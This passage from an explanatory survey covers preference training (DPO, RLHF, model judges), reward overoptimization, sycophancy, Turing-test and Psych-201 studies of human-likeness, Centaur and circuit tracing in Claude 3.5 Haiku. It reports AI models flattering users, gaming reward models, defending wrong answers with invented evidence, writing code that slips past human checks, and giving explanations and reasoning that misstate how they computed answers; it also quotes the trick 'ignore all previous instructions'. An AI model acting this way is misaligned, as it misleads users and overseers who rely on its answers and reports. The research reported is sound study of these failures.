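The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. That leaves a loss containing only the policy and the reference model:

−log σ(β log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)])

In the flattery example at β = 0.5, the best policy raises the flattering share from 20 to 58 per cent and lowers the blunt share from 80 to 42. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old share are 1.06 and −0.64. Multiplying their difference by β gives 0.85, the same lead that the reward model gave to flattery. With exact training, DPO therefore ends at the same policy as RLHF and amplifies a majority taste just as much.

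Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is larger when the model currently ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, and those of PPO-based RLHF 57 per cent of the time at best. Human raters who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's appeal to its simpler and more stable training.

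DPO has become popular among developers of open models, including the team that built Olmo 3. But Swamy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers of the most capable models nearly always trained a reward model and then used RL.

### Letting a model do the judging

A language model can also make the comparisons. People write down principles, such as "correct a false claim even if the user seems attached to it", and a model picks whichever answer follows them better. Developers then use its choices to train a reward model, or use them directly in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) as an early case, in which people contributed to the judgements about harmlessness mainly by writing a rubric. Written principles give developers back a little of the control they have when they design software.

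When a model replaces the human raters, the mathematics stays the same, so training amplifies the model's leanings instead of the raters'. If the model chose the blunt answer 90 per cent of the time, the share of flattering answers would fall from 20 to about 3 per cent at β = 1, which would be an improvement only if the model were right to prefer the blunt answer.

Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to evaluate summaries. When the prompt asked only which summary was better, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive ones than people did. Its choices were closer to people's when the prompt also asked it to consider conciseness. With either prompt, it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Using a model as a judge can therefore save a lot of human effort, but someone still has to compare its choices with people's and reword the prompt where they differ.

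### Why judging can be easier to learn than producing

In practice, training a separate reward model and then using it for RL usually gives better results than DPO, even though DPO would seem to have the advantage. The comparisons contain everything the developers know about the raters' preferences. A reward model can lose some of that information but can't add to it, and the answers a policy generates during RL contain no new human judgements. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, and they investigate why the results differ in practice.

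They trained models to summarise Reddit posts by two routes, using the same starting model, human comparisons and optimiser for both. The direct route was ordinary DPO. In the other, they trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to rank 25 new summaries that the policy generated for each post. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries became a new pair for DPO. This second route shares the two features of RL with PPO that matter here, a separate reward model and training on the policy's own summaries, but it doesn't use PPO.

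Training with a reward model won by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the evaluator, and the gap stayed about the same when the amount of training data changed. Using a reward model also improved a policy that DPO had already fitted to the same comparisons. Among several explanations tested, extra training steps didn't account for the gap, and nearly tripling the number of posts used for practice made almost no difference.

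Their preferred explanation is that judging can be easier to learn than producing. A system can judge a route through a maze by checking that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it has to choose the right turn at every junction. If the rule for judging is simpler, a network can learn it from fewer comparisons, and the system being trained can then find good behaviour by practising against that judge. A system trained with DPO has to learn the harder skill directly from the comparisons.

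If this is right, the advantage should disappear when producing an output is no harder than judging it. Swamy and colleagues tried two tasks of this kind. For two-word summaries, the separate judge added only about 1 point. It brought no gain in the other task, where they scored each summary by how many words it shared, in order, with a reference summary. A judge has to know the reference summary to do this, and a system that knows it can write it out.

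The explanation's risky prediction held in both cases. But all these experiments involved summarising, and the researchers claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. The explanation also implies that DPO would catch up given enough comparisons.

### Rising scores and falling quality

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those that raters have compared. RL favours whichever answers score highest, including those the reward model has overrated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as this optimization continues.

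"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because measuring overoptimisation with people would have taken far too many judgements. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimised a policy against each of them. During optimisation, the policy's score from the smaller model kept rising, while its score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose at first and then fell.

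They optimised the policy in two ways. One was RL. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the "true" score follows

- best-of-n: d(a − bd)
- RL: d(a − b log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly the reward model starts to mislead. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the true score with best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers, and the entire gain is gone by d = 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000.

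Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. If its score were true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, half of any increase in the score would be real, and true quality would never fall. The fall must have another cause, likely that the reward model gives inaccurate scores to answers unlike those it learned from.

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near familiar answers. In these experiments, however, a policy trained with the penalty did no better than one trained without it that had moved the same distance from its starting point. The penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

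Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve used for RL to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length, which these methods often exploit, didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also treats the rise and fall in quality as common to training with and without a reward model.

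Gao's experiments used a model as the standard of quality, so the decline shows only how far one reward model can diverge from another. Using human raters adds another problem, because even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would share their mistakes.

### Raters who prefer agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with what a user says or implies even when it's false. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a study by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed preference data that Anthropic had published. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, and optimising for the raters' preferences sometimes made answers less truthful.

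The best-known case of sycophancy came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites reports in which OpenAI attributes such regressions to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. That explanation fits the GPT-4o case, but a company's account of its own mistake can't separate the effect of the preference data from the effects of the update's other changes.

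Shapira and colleagues work out when training on a reward makes sycophancy worse. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ the same average over the correcting ones, and Z the average over all of them. The agreeing share then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

In the flattery example at β = 1, the share rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.33 − 1)/1.27 = 0.17, from 20 to 37 per cent.

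The paper concludes that a model which almost never agrees with false beliefs is safe from this effect, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This is true only when optimisation is mild. If 0.1 per cent of answers were flattering at the start and raters' tastes stayed the same, the share would rise to 0.23 per cent at β = 1, but to 83 per cent at β = 0.1.

Stronger optimisation, meaning a smaller β, can even turn a decrease in flattery into an increase. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while 99 out of 100 flattering answers have a reward of 0 and the last has a reward of 5. At β = 1, training reduces flattery, since m₁ is 2.5 and m₀ is 2.7. At β = 0.5, training increases it, since the single answer with a reward of 5 raises m₁ to 221, while m₀ is only 7.4. Developers who tested only β = 1 would not see this increase.

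Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions from standard tests and added a user's wrong suggestion or doubt. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of n answers made sycophancy more common on those questions as n grew, and less common on the rest.

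These reward models preferred the correction more often than not. But on the large minority of questions where they preferred agreement, optimisation makes a model more likely to agree with the user's mistake, and better answers to other questions don't help someone who asks one of these. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned model it started from. However, the agreeing and correcting answers were written to explicit instructions, so they may differ from what a model would write unprompted.

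Sycophancy can also arise without RLHF. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning on answers that a model had rewritten in a warmer tone. The instructions told the rewriting model to reassure users and validate their feelings while keeping every factual detail unchanged. The trained models still became less reliable and more sycophantic. Because the study used neither a reward model nor RL, the result isn't evidence about RLHF itself. It does suggest that developers who want a warmer assistant may get a less truthful one even if they never optimise for approval.

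### Wrong answers that persuade

In the sycophancy tests, the data already contained the raters' preference for agreement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* whether training a model could also make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers used two tasks with known solutions. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the arguments, with three minutes for each, and 10 computing and engineering students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could write their own tests and run the code. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

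For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

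| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | – | 18.3 points higher |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The raters' overall error rate rose each time, reaching 58.5 per cent in the first case, which is worse than chance.

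After RLHF, the reading models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but false arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the errors people usually look for, so its faulty programs passed the students' tests. Training made whatever scored well more common, and a convincing wrong answer scored as well as a right one, so these results can be explained without assuming that the models intended to deceive.

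The models had 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model might have found it easier to raise its score by being right. The programming reward also imitated human checking, although it agreed with the students almost as closely as they agreed with each other. Still, these results are stronger evidence than those from the experiments with a synthetic rater, because real people did the final judging and were fooled more often.

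### Closing the gap between approval and quality

Giving raters more time may not be enough to prevent misleading answers, because it doesn't protect users who read the answers in a hurry. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the people whose judgements trained the first reading model had no time limit, but RLHF on those judgements still produced answers that misled other people, who had only three minutes.

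Detecting the problem from inside the model didn't work either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on programs that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF. Success at detecting deliberately trained deception may therefore be weak evidence that a detector will catch deception that arises unintentionally.

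Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward. Their method subtracts a penalty λ from any answer that agrees with a user's false belief, with

λ = β log(m₁/m₀)

whenever m₁ is larger than m₀, and no penalty otherwise. In the flattery example λ is 0.85, which exactly cancels the raters' preference and returns the flattering share to 20 per cent. They prove that, of all the policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one stays closest to ordinary RLHF. The penalty only stops training from adding sycophancy, so whatever the starting model already had remains.

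They haven't tested this version in training, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. A reliable detector of agreement is hard to build, since a user's belief may be only implied and an answer can support it by leaving something out. Optimising against a faulty detector may also train the policy to exploit its faults.

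Who does the rating may also matter. A rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it, and this is most likely when the rater and the user are the same person. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own prompts, as they do on Chatbot Arena, than when someone else does the rating. This is still a conjecture, but developers could test it fairly cheaply by collecting both kinds of rating for the same answers.

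## How closely trained systems match human behaviour

Human-likeness is how closely a system's behaviour matches that of people, as distinct from how well it serves them. RLHF trains a model to give answers people prefer, which may differ from the answers they would give themselves. A system can look very human-like on one test and fail another.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with two slot machines to show that a program can predict a player's choices accurately without playing like that player. Machine A pays out 80 per cent of the time and machine B 20 per cent, until the two swap without warning after round 50. Suppose a player sticks with A for 54 rounds, realises that it now pays out less often, and plays B for the other 46. A program that always predicts "the same as last time" is wrong about her only once in 99 predictions.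 But if the program plays the game itself, starting with A, it chooses A for all 100 rounds because it only repeats its own last choice.

Human-likeness therefore needs at least three separate tests:

- Passing: can the system convince someone who is chatting with it that it is a person?
- Prediction: given what a person has done so far, how much probability does the system give to what the person does next?
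- Generation: when the system acts alone from the beginning, does the whole course of its behaviour resemble a person's?

### Five minutes of conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research. They played 1,023 valid games.

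Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with two sets of instructions. In the basic set, they told each model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The other set added the persona of a young introvert who uses slang and knows internet culture. They chose this persona because it had done best in a trial of five prompts on seven models. They also tested GPT-4o with the basic instructions, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows handwritten rules.

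The table shows how often interrogators took the AI system for the human:

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

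The interrogators usually spotted ELIZA, so a score near 50 per cent does not simply mean that they were guessing. But they chose this sixty-year-old script over a real person in almost a quarter of its games, which makes five minutes of chat a not very demanding test.

A perfect copy of the human participants would be chosen as the human half the time. GPT-4.5 was chosen 73 per cent of the time, so it was behaving differently from the people it competed against, and interrogators took the difference as a sign of being human. The test therefore measures how well a system fits the interrogator's idea of a person, much as a reward model measures how well an answer fits the raters' idea of a good one.

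Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they said something strange or tried a known trick such as "ignore all previous instructions", though few tried either. They also tended to be right when they chose the witness who didn't know something as the human. To pass, a model has to show less knowledge than it has, much as Maia-2 did when it imitated novices.

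Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its score. The model could already write like a human, but to do so reliably it needed a description of what kind of human to be, not just an instruction to seem human.

### Predicting the next response

Unlike a conversation with a stranger, a psychology experiment provides a record of how a particular person responded. Binz, Akata and colleagues collected such records in a dataset called Psych-201 for *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). It holds 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments on subjects such as gambling, memory, moral judgement and grammar. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, everything the person saw and every response. Psych-201 extends an earlier dataset, Psych-101, which covers 160 experiments with more than 60,000 participants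 and 10 million choices.

To score well, a model has to predict people's errors as well as their correct answers. In one experiment, people press E if a word exists in English and R if it doesn't. The participant in the paper's sample transcript correctly rejects "bunkpunk" but also rejects "seaplane". A model that gave the correct key for "seaplane" a 99 per cent probability would have a loss of 4.6 on that response, compared with only 1.6 for a model that allowed a 20 per cent chance of a mistake.

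The score is the average negative log-likelihood of the responses, each predicted from the session so far. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, which means it typically assigned a probability of about 21 per cent to what the person did. That isn't necessarily poor, because some of the tasks, such as free word association, allow thousands of possible responses.

Binz and colleagues then compared base models from three families (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3) with their post-trained versions. In almost every pair, the base model predicted people better. They report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They calculate it for each experiment and then average over the experiments:

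| Post-trained version | Average loss of human-likeness (d) |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (follows users' requests) | 0.11 |
| Reasoning (works through problems step by step) | 0.14 |
| Vision (also handles images) | 0.07 |

These effects are small, since even a d of 0.2 counts as small by the usual convention. If the scores of two models form bell curves 0.11 standard deviations apart, a random score from the worse model will be worse than a random score from the better one 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. The finding is persuasive because it is consistent across model families, sizes and types of post-training. But post-training might matter a lot or hardly at all for the particular experiment a researcher wants to simulate, and the average can't be used to tell which.

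In the Qwen family, the gap between base and instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so the newer assistants don't necessarily predict people worse than the older ones did, but post-training now removes more of the predictive ability that models gain in pretraining. Other developers' models may not follow this trend.

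The researchers presented the transcripts as plain text, which might have put assistants at a disadvantage because they normally work in a chat format. But the assistants did even worse in the chat format.

### Why post-training might have this effect

An obvious possible explanation is that post-training makes models overconfident. RLHF can turn a majority preference into near-uniform behaviour, which makes a model underestimate how much people vary. In the example of the skip in the road, the policy that gave going left a probability of 0.9 had a higher loss than the one that gave it 0.7. Both would still predict the next driver's choice correctly equally often, because both rate left as more likely.

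Binz and colleagues tested whether overconfidence was the whole problem. If it were, post-trained models would pick out the most common human response as often as the base models. On the experiments with a fixed set of choices, they did so less often. Post-training must therefore have changed some of the models' predictions about which response is most likely, as well as how confident they are.

The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models predict people well in language experiments because they are models of human language, and that post-training makes them worse models of it. In reasoning experiments, people rely on rules of thumb and make predictable mistakes. A base model may have learned these from human writing, and training on correct answers may overwrite them.

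This is a plausible conjecture, but the study doesn't test it. An instruction-tuned model has usually been through fine-tuning on demonstrations, preference tuning and some RL. The study compares the model before and after all of these stages together, so it can't show how much of the loss, if any, comes from RLHF. Binz and colleagues also describe RLHF as designed to maximise user engagement, which is inaccurate for systems such as InstructGPT, whose reward came from paid raters judging the answers. Olmo 3 would be a good model for investigating the cause, because its developers released a version from each stage of training.

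### Telling the model who the person is

Researchers who use language models in place of human participants often begin the prompt by describing the person they want to simulate. Earlier studies found that this can make a model's answers resemble those of a population. Binz and colleagues tested whether it helps predict individuals. They put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers where available.

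It made almost no difference, with effects ranging from d = −0.02, which is slightly harmful, to d = 0.02. The result was the same in developmental experiments, where age should be informative because children and adults are known to behave differently.

However, the model was given these details alongside the transcript. By the fiftieth round of a gambling game, it has seen 49 of the person's choices, and knowing her age may add little. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about predicting someone whose behaviour the model hasn't seen. It does fit the results from chess, where a player's past games made predictions of that player's moves more accurate. Past behaviour seems to predict a person's choices better than a description of the person does.

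It also doesn't contradict the Turing test results, where a persona made a great difference. In that test, the system could imitate any believable young introvert.

### Training a model to predict participants

Post-training can also increase human-likeness if developers train for it. Binz's group had shown this a year earlier in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Psych-101 to predict the participants' choices. The resulting model, Centaur, is a behavioural clone of people taking part in experiments.

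For each experiment, the researchers trained on 90 per cent of the data and tested on the rest, which came from different people. They compared Centaur with cognitive models, sets of equations that psychologists devised for particular tasks. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better in 159 of the 160 experiments, according to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. Namazova and colleagues point out that this comparison puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage, because psychologists normally fit such a model to some of a person's choices and test it on the same person's other choices.

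Centaur also behaved like people when researchers changed the tasks. The New York Times (2025) describes a game in which people steer a spaceship in search of treasure. When the researchers replaced the spaceship with a flying carpet, people kept their old strategy and so did Centaur. Cathleen O'Grady's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news article in *Science*, reports that Centaur's choices also resembled people's when a third slot machine was added to a gambling game. Centaur was not trained on logic questions, but it tended to get the same ones right and wrong as people do.

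In the 2026 study, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the experiments that Psych-201 had added, none of which it had trained on. It predicted people's behaviour better than it had before fine-tuning. The average d was 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true average is probably between about 0.1 and 0.5. A gain of 0.28 is modest, but it is more than twice the size of the loss from instruction tuning.

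### Predicting people without knowing the task

People's choices often follow patterns that have little to do with the task, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice or to alternate. A model can use these patterns to predict someone's choices without representing the problem the person is trying to solve. Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) concludes that much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models comes from these patterns. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the input included no task, and in some other tasks it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were removed.

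Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took this further on the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best. They altered the transcripts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions and kept the record of what the person saw and did.
- They removed everything except the sequence of keys the person pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order that began "You must always output the character J" and claimed to override everything else.

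With no instructions or with the false order, Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the key presses, it did so on two. (*Live Science*, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, gives the false order as "Please choose option A", but the paper's order was to output J.)

Liu and Ding argue that a model that understood the false order to press J would have answered J every time, and that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues instead. The first part of that argument is doubtful, because Centaur was trained to predict what a person does, even if she ignores the order. In one task, people press I to plant a tree and J to reject it. If a transcript opens with an order to press J but then shows someone planting the leafy trees and rejecting the bare ones, she is plainly ignoring the order, and the sensible prediction is that she will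 continue.

The result of the test with only the key presses is harder to dismiss, because a model with no information about the trees or the points still beat the cognitive models, which are equations written for the task. So although beating cognitive models was the main evidence for Centaur, it doesn't show that Centaur has captured how people respond to the task. Centaur did predict significantly better in all four tasks when given the full original text, so it was using at least some of the task information. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told *Live Science* that the critique doesn't refute the broader research programme but does shift the burden of proof.

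The gain on new experiments is good evidence that Centaur learned more than the peculiarities of the 160 experiments in its training data, but it only partly answers this criticism. People repeat themselves and alternate in new experiments too, so a shortcut based on those habits would also work there. To tell whether the gain comes from such a shortcut, researchers would need to repeat the tests of Liu and Ding, or of Xie and Zhu, on the new experiments.

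### Letting the model take part

In every prediction test, the model works from a real person's earlier choices, so a wrong prediction doesn't carry into the next one. When the model acts alone, it builds on its own earlier choices, and its mistakes can compound, as they do in driving systems trained to imitate human drivers.

Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur this way on three tasks, including the game in which two slot machines swap, here after 50 rounds. They compared Centaur with a Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of learning from rewards. It estimates what each machine is worth and, with the settings they used, moves the estimate halfway towards each new result. If its estimates are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, it chooses A 82 per cent of the time. After three plays of A without a payout, its estimate for A falls to 0.1, and it chooses A only 44 per cent of the time. People likewise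 switch a few rounds after the swap.

Centaur predicted this learner's choices better than the Llama model did, but when it played alone, it responded only weakly to the swap. In some runs it never changed machine, and in others it moved between the two as if at random. Llama's predictions were worse, but it played more like the learner. This part of the study shows that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and still be worse at reproducing it. Because the learner was the Rescorla–Wagner model and not a person, the results don't measure exactly how far Centaur is from human players.

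The other two tasks did use data from people:

- In a game with two slot machines, players made four choices under instruction and then had either one or six free choices. People with six choices left experiment more, since they have time to use what they find out. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a model built for such tasks, but when it played alone, the number of choices left didn't affect it as it affects people.
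- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and adapt when it changes. Centaur had not trained on this one. It kept to old rules for too long, and abandoned correct ones, much more often than people do. A specialised model did better at both prediction and generation.

Bowers and colleagues found cruder mismatches between Centaur and people. Centaur had predicted people's performance on a short-term memory test in which they repeat a list of digits. People can usually manage about seven. When the researchers gave Centaur longer lists, it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly (Bowers, 2025). It also gave accurate responses in one millisecond when prompted to do so.

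The test uses lists of 256 digits because they are far longer than those in ordinary experiments, and therefore unlike anything in Centaur's training. Someone who remembers seven digits out of ten won't remember 256 out of 256, because the same memory limit applies to both lists. The whole list remains available in Centaur's input, so it has no such limit and can imitate the effects only in the range its training data covers.

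Some evidence suggests a closer match. The New York Times reports that when Centaur played the spaceship game alone, it developed the same search strategies as the volunteers. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) goes further and describes the data such models generate as "often difficult to distinguish from human behavior". This is hard to reconcile with the slot machine and card results. The same paper also says researchers must keep checking any simulator against data from people.

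The Centaur team has conceded some points, but its 2026 paper doesn't answer the critics in detail. Binz told *The New York Times* that Centaur doesn't yet amount to a theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". Namazova and colleagues thank him for feedback on how to use and evaluate the model. *Live Science* asked the Centaur team about Liu and Ding's study but had received no answer when it published. The 2026 paper reports the gain in prediction on new experiments but doesn't test how Centaur behaves when it acts alone.

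An imperfect simulator can still be useful if researchers don't rely on it for the final answer. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur in place of participants while AI agents proposed and revised theories of behaviour. The resulting theories predicted new data from real people better than the standard theories the agents started from. Centaur only had to behave enough like people to show which of two theories was better and where the weaker one went wrong. The paper warns that this kind of search could produce a theory of Centaur instead of people, and that comparing theories on Centaur's own data would never reveal this error. It recommends moving to human participants as soon as the experiments depart from what Centaur was trained on, or the competing theories no longer make clearly different predictions.

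## What happens inside a system that behaves like a person

Centaur predicted people's choices better than psychologists' models did, yet in some of the same games it didn't play as a person would. Quite different processes can produce the same behaviour, and the difference may show only when conditions change.

Two programs can both correctly add any two numbers from 0 to 99 while working in different ways. One looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums. The other adds the ones, carries if necessary and adds the tens, as children learn at school. Only the second can add 136 + 59, because the table has no entry for it. Corrupting one table entry affects one sum, while deleting the carrying step from the second program causes errors in all 4,500 sums that need a carry. Researchers can find out which process a system uses by looking inside it, interfering with it or giving it a new task.

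### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly answers 95. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that it uses at least two paths at the same time:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and gets "near 92".
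- Another path finds the last digit. It combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and gets "ends in 5".

The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. Neither path carries a digit. The estimate can be rough, because the right answer is still the closest if the error is less than 5.

Reading this off the model's neurons is hard, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method the team used instead:

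1. Train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers, using a much larger set of units called features. The loss adds a penalty for active features to the reconstruction error, so only a few are active at once. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. Many of them match a recognisable concept, such as "ends in 6".
2. For one prompt, substitute the features for the neurons and add a correction for whatever they fail to reproduce. Hold the attention pattern fixed. (Attention is the part of the model that moves information between tokens.)
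3. Calculate how strongly each feature drives each later one. With attention fixed, this is simply the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of these contributions.
4. Remove the weak connections, then group and label the remaining features by hand. For addition, the researchers could check each label against all 10,000 sums.
5. Change some features in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

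The diagram includes features for particular combinations, such as "6 plus 9", and the network needs them. A feature adds up its weighted inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature were meant to detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since the same numbers appear in both pairs of sums. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which make 4 and 6. The model avoids this problem with an intermediate step much like the table of single-digit sums that children memorise.

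Interfering with the model gave the most convincing evidence. When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for the 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98. The size path still supplied the first digit, 9, and the last digit, 8, matched 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the 9 should then have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The evidence that the two paths are separate is stronger than the evidence for exactly how they combine.

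The same features also work outside arithmetic questions. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number. When the model completes a citation to volume 36, the "6 plus 9" feature helps produce the year. Replacing that feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the year to 1998. So the model had learned something more general than the answers to particular sums.

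### An explanation copied from people

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced how the model computed 95 in that conversation and found the same parallel paths.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them using whatever method gradient descent found. Its explanation closely resembles what a person would write but doesn't describe what the model did. People often describe their own skills poorly too, like the driver who can't say when she brakes, so a wrong explanation doesn't by itself make the model different from them.

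Written reasoning can mislead in the same way. In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, after the user had suggested that the answer was 4. It wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the trace showed that it had got this number by dividing 4 by 5.

Other traces look more like what a person might do. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin, though it also had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. When writing a rhyming couplet, the model activated features for possible final words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", before starting the second line. If the researchers inserted a different word at that point, the line ended with that word in 70 per cent of tests on 25 poems.

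These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Some of its gaps are serious:

- Because the method holds attention fixed, it can't explain why the model attends to one thing over another. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the diagram traced the answer "B" to features marking B as correct, but not to whatever had identified 1945.
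- The features reproduce the model imperfectly, with an error of about 22 per cent for Haiku. In a smaller test model, substituting them throughout gave the same next token on only half of a set of test prompts.
- The predicted effects of a change are reasonably accurate one layer later but get much worse over many layers.
- People label the features, and the team at first mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for an "ends in 5" feature.

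None of this undermines the main finding about addition, since changing the features changed the answer. But that finding concerns short sums in a model that is now two years old, and newer models may add differently.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A new task can also expose a difference in process. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the paths of planets, then tested whether it had learned the physics behind them. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be next. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that falls with the square of the distance, and his law also applies to problems that don't involve ellipses.

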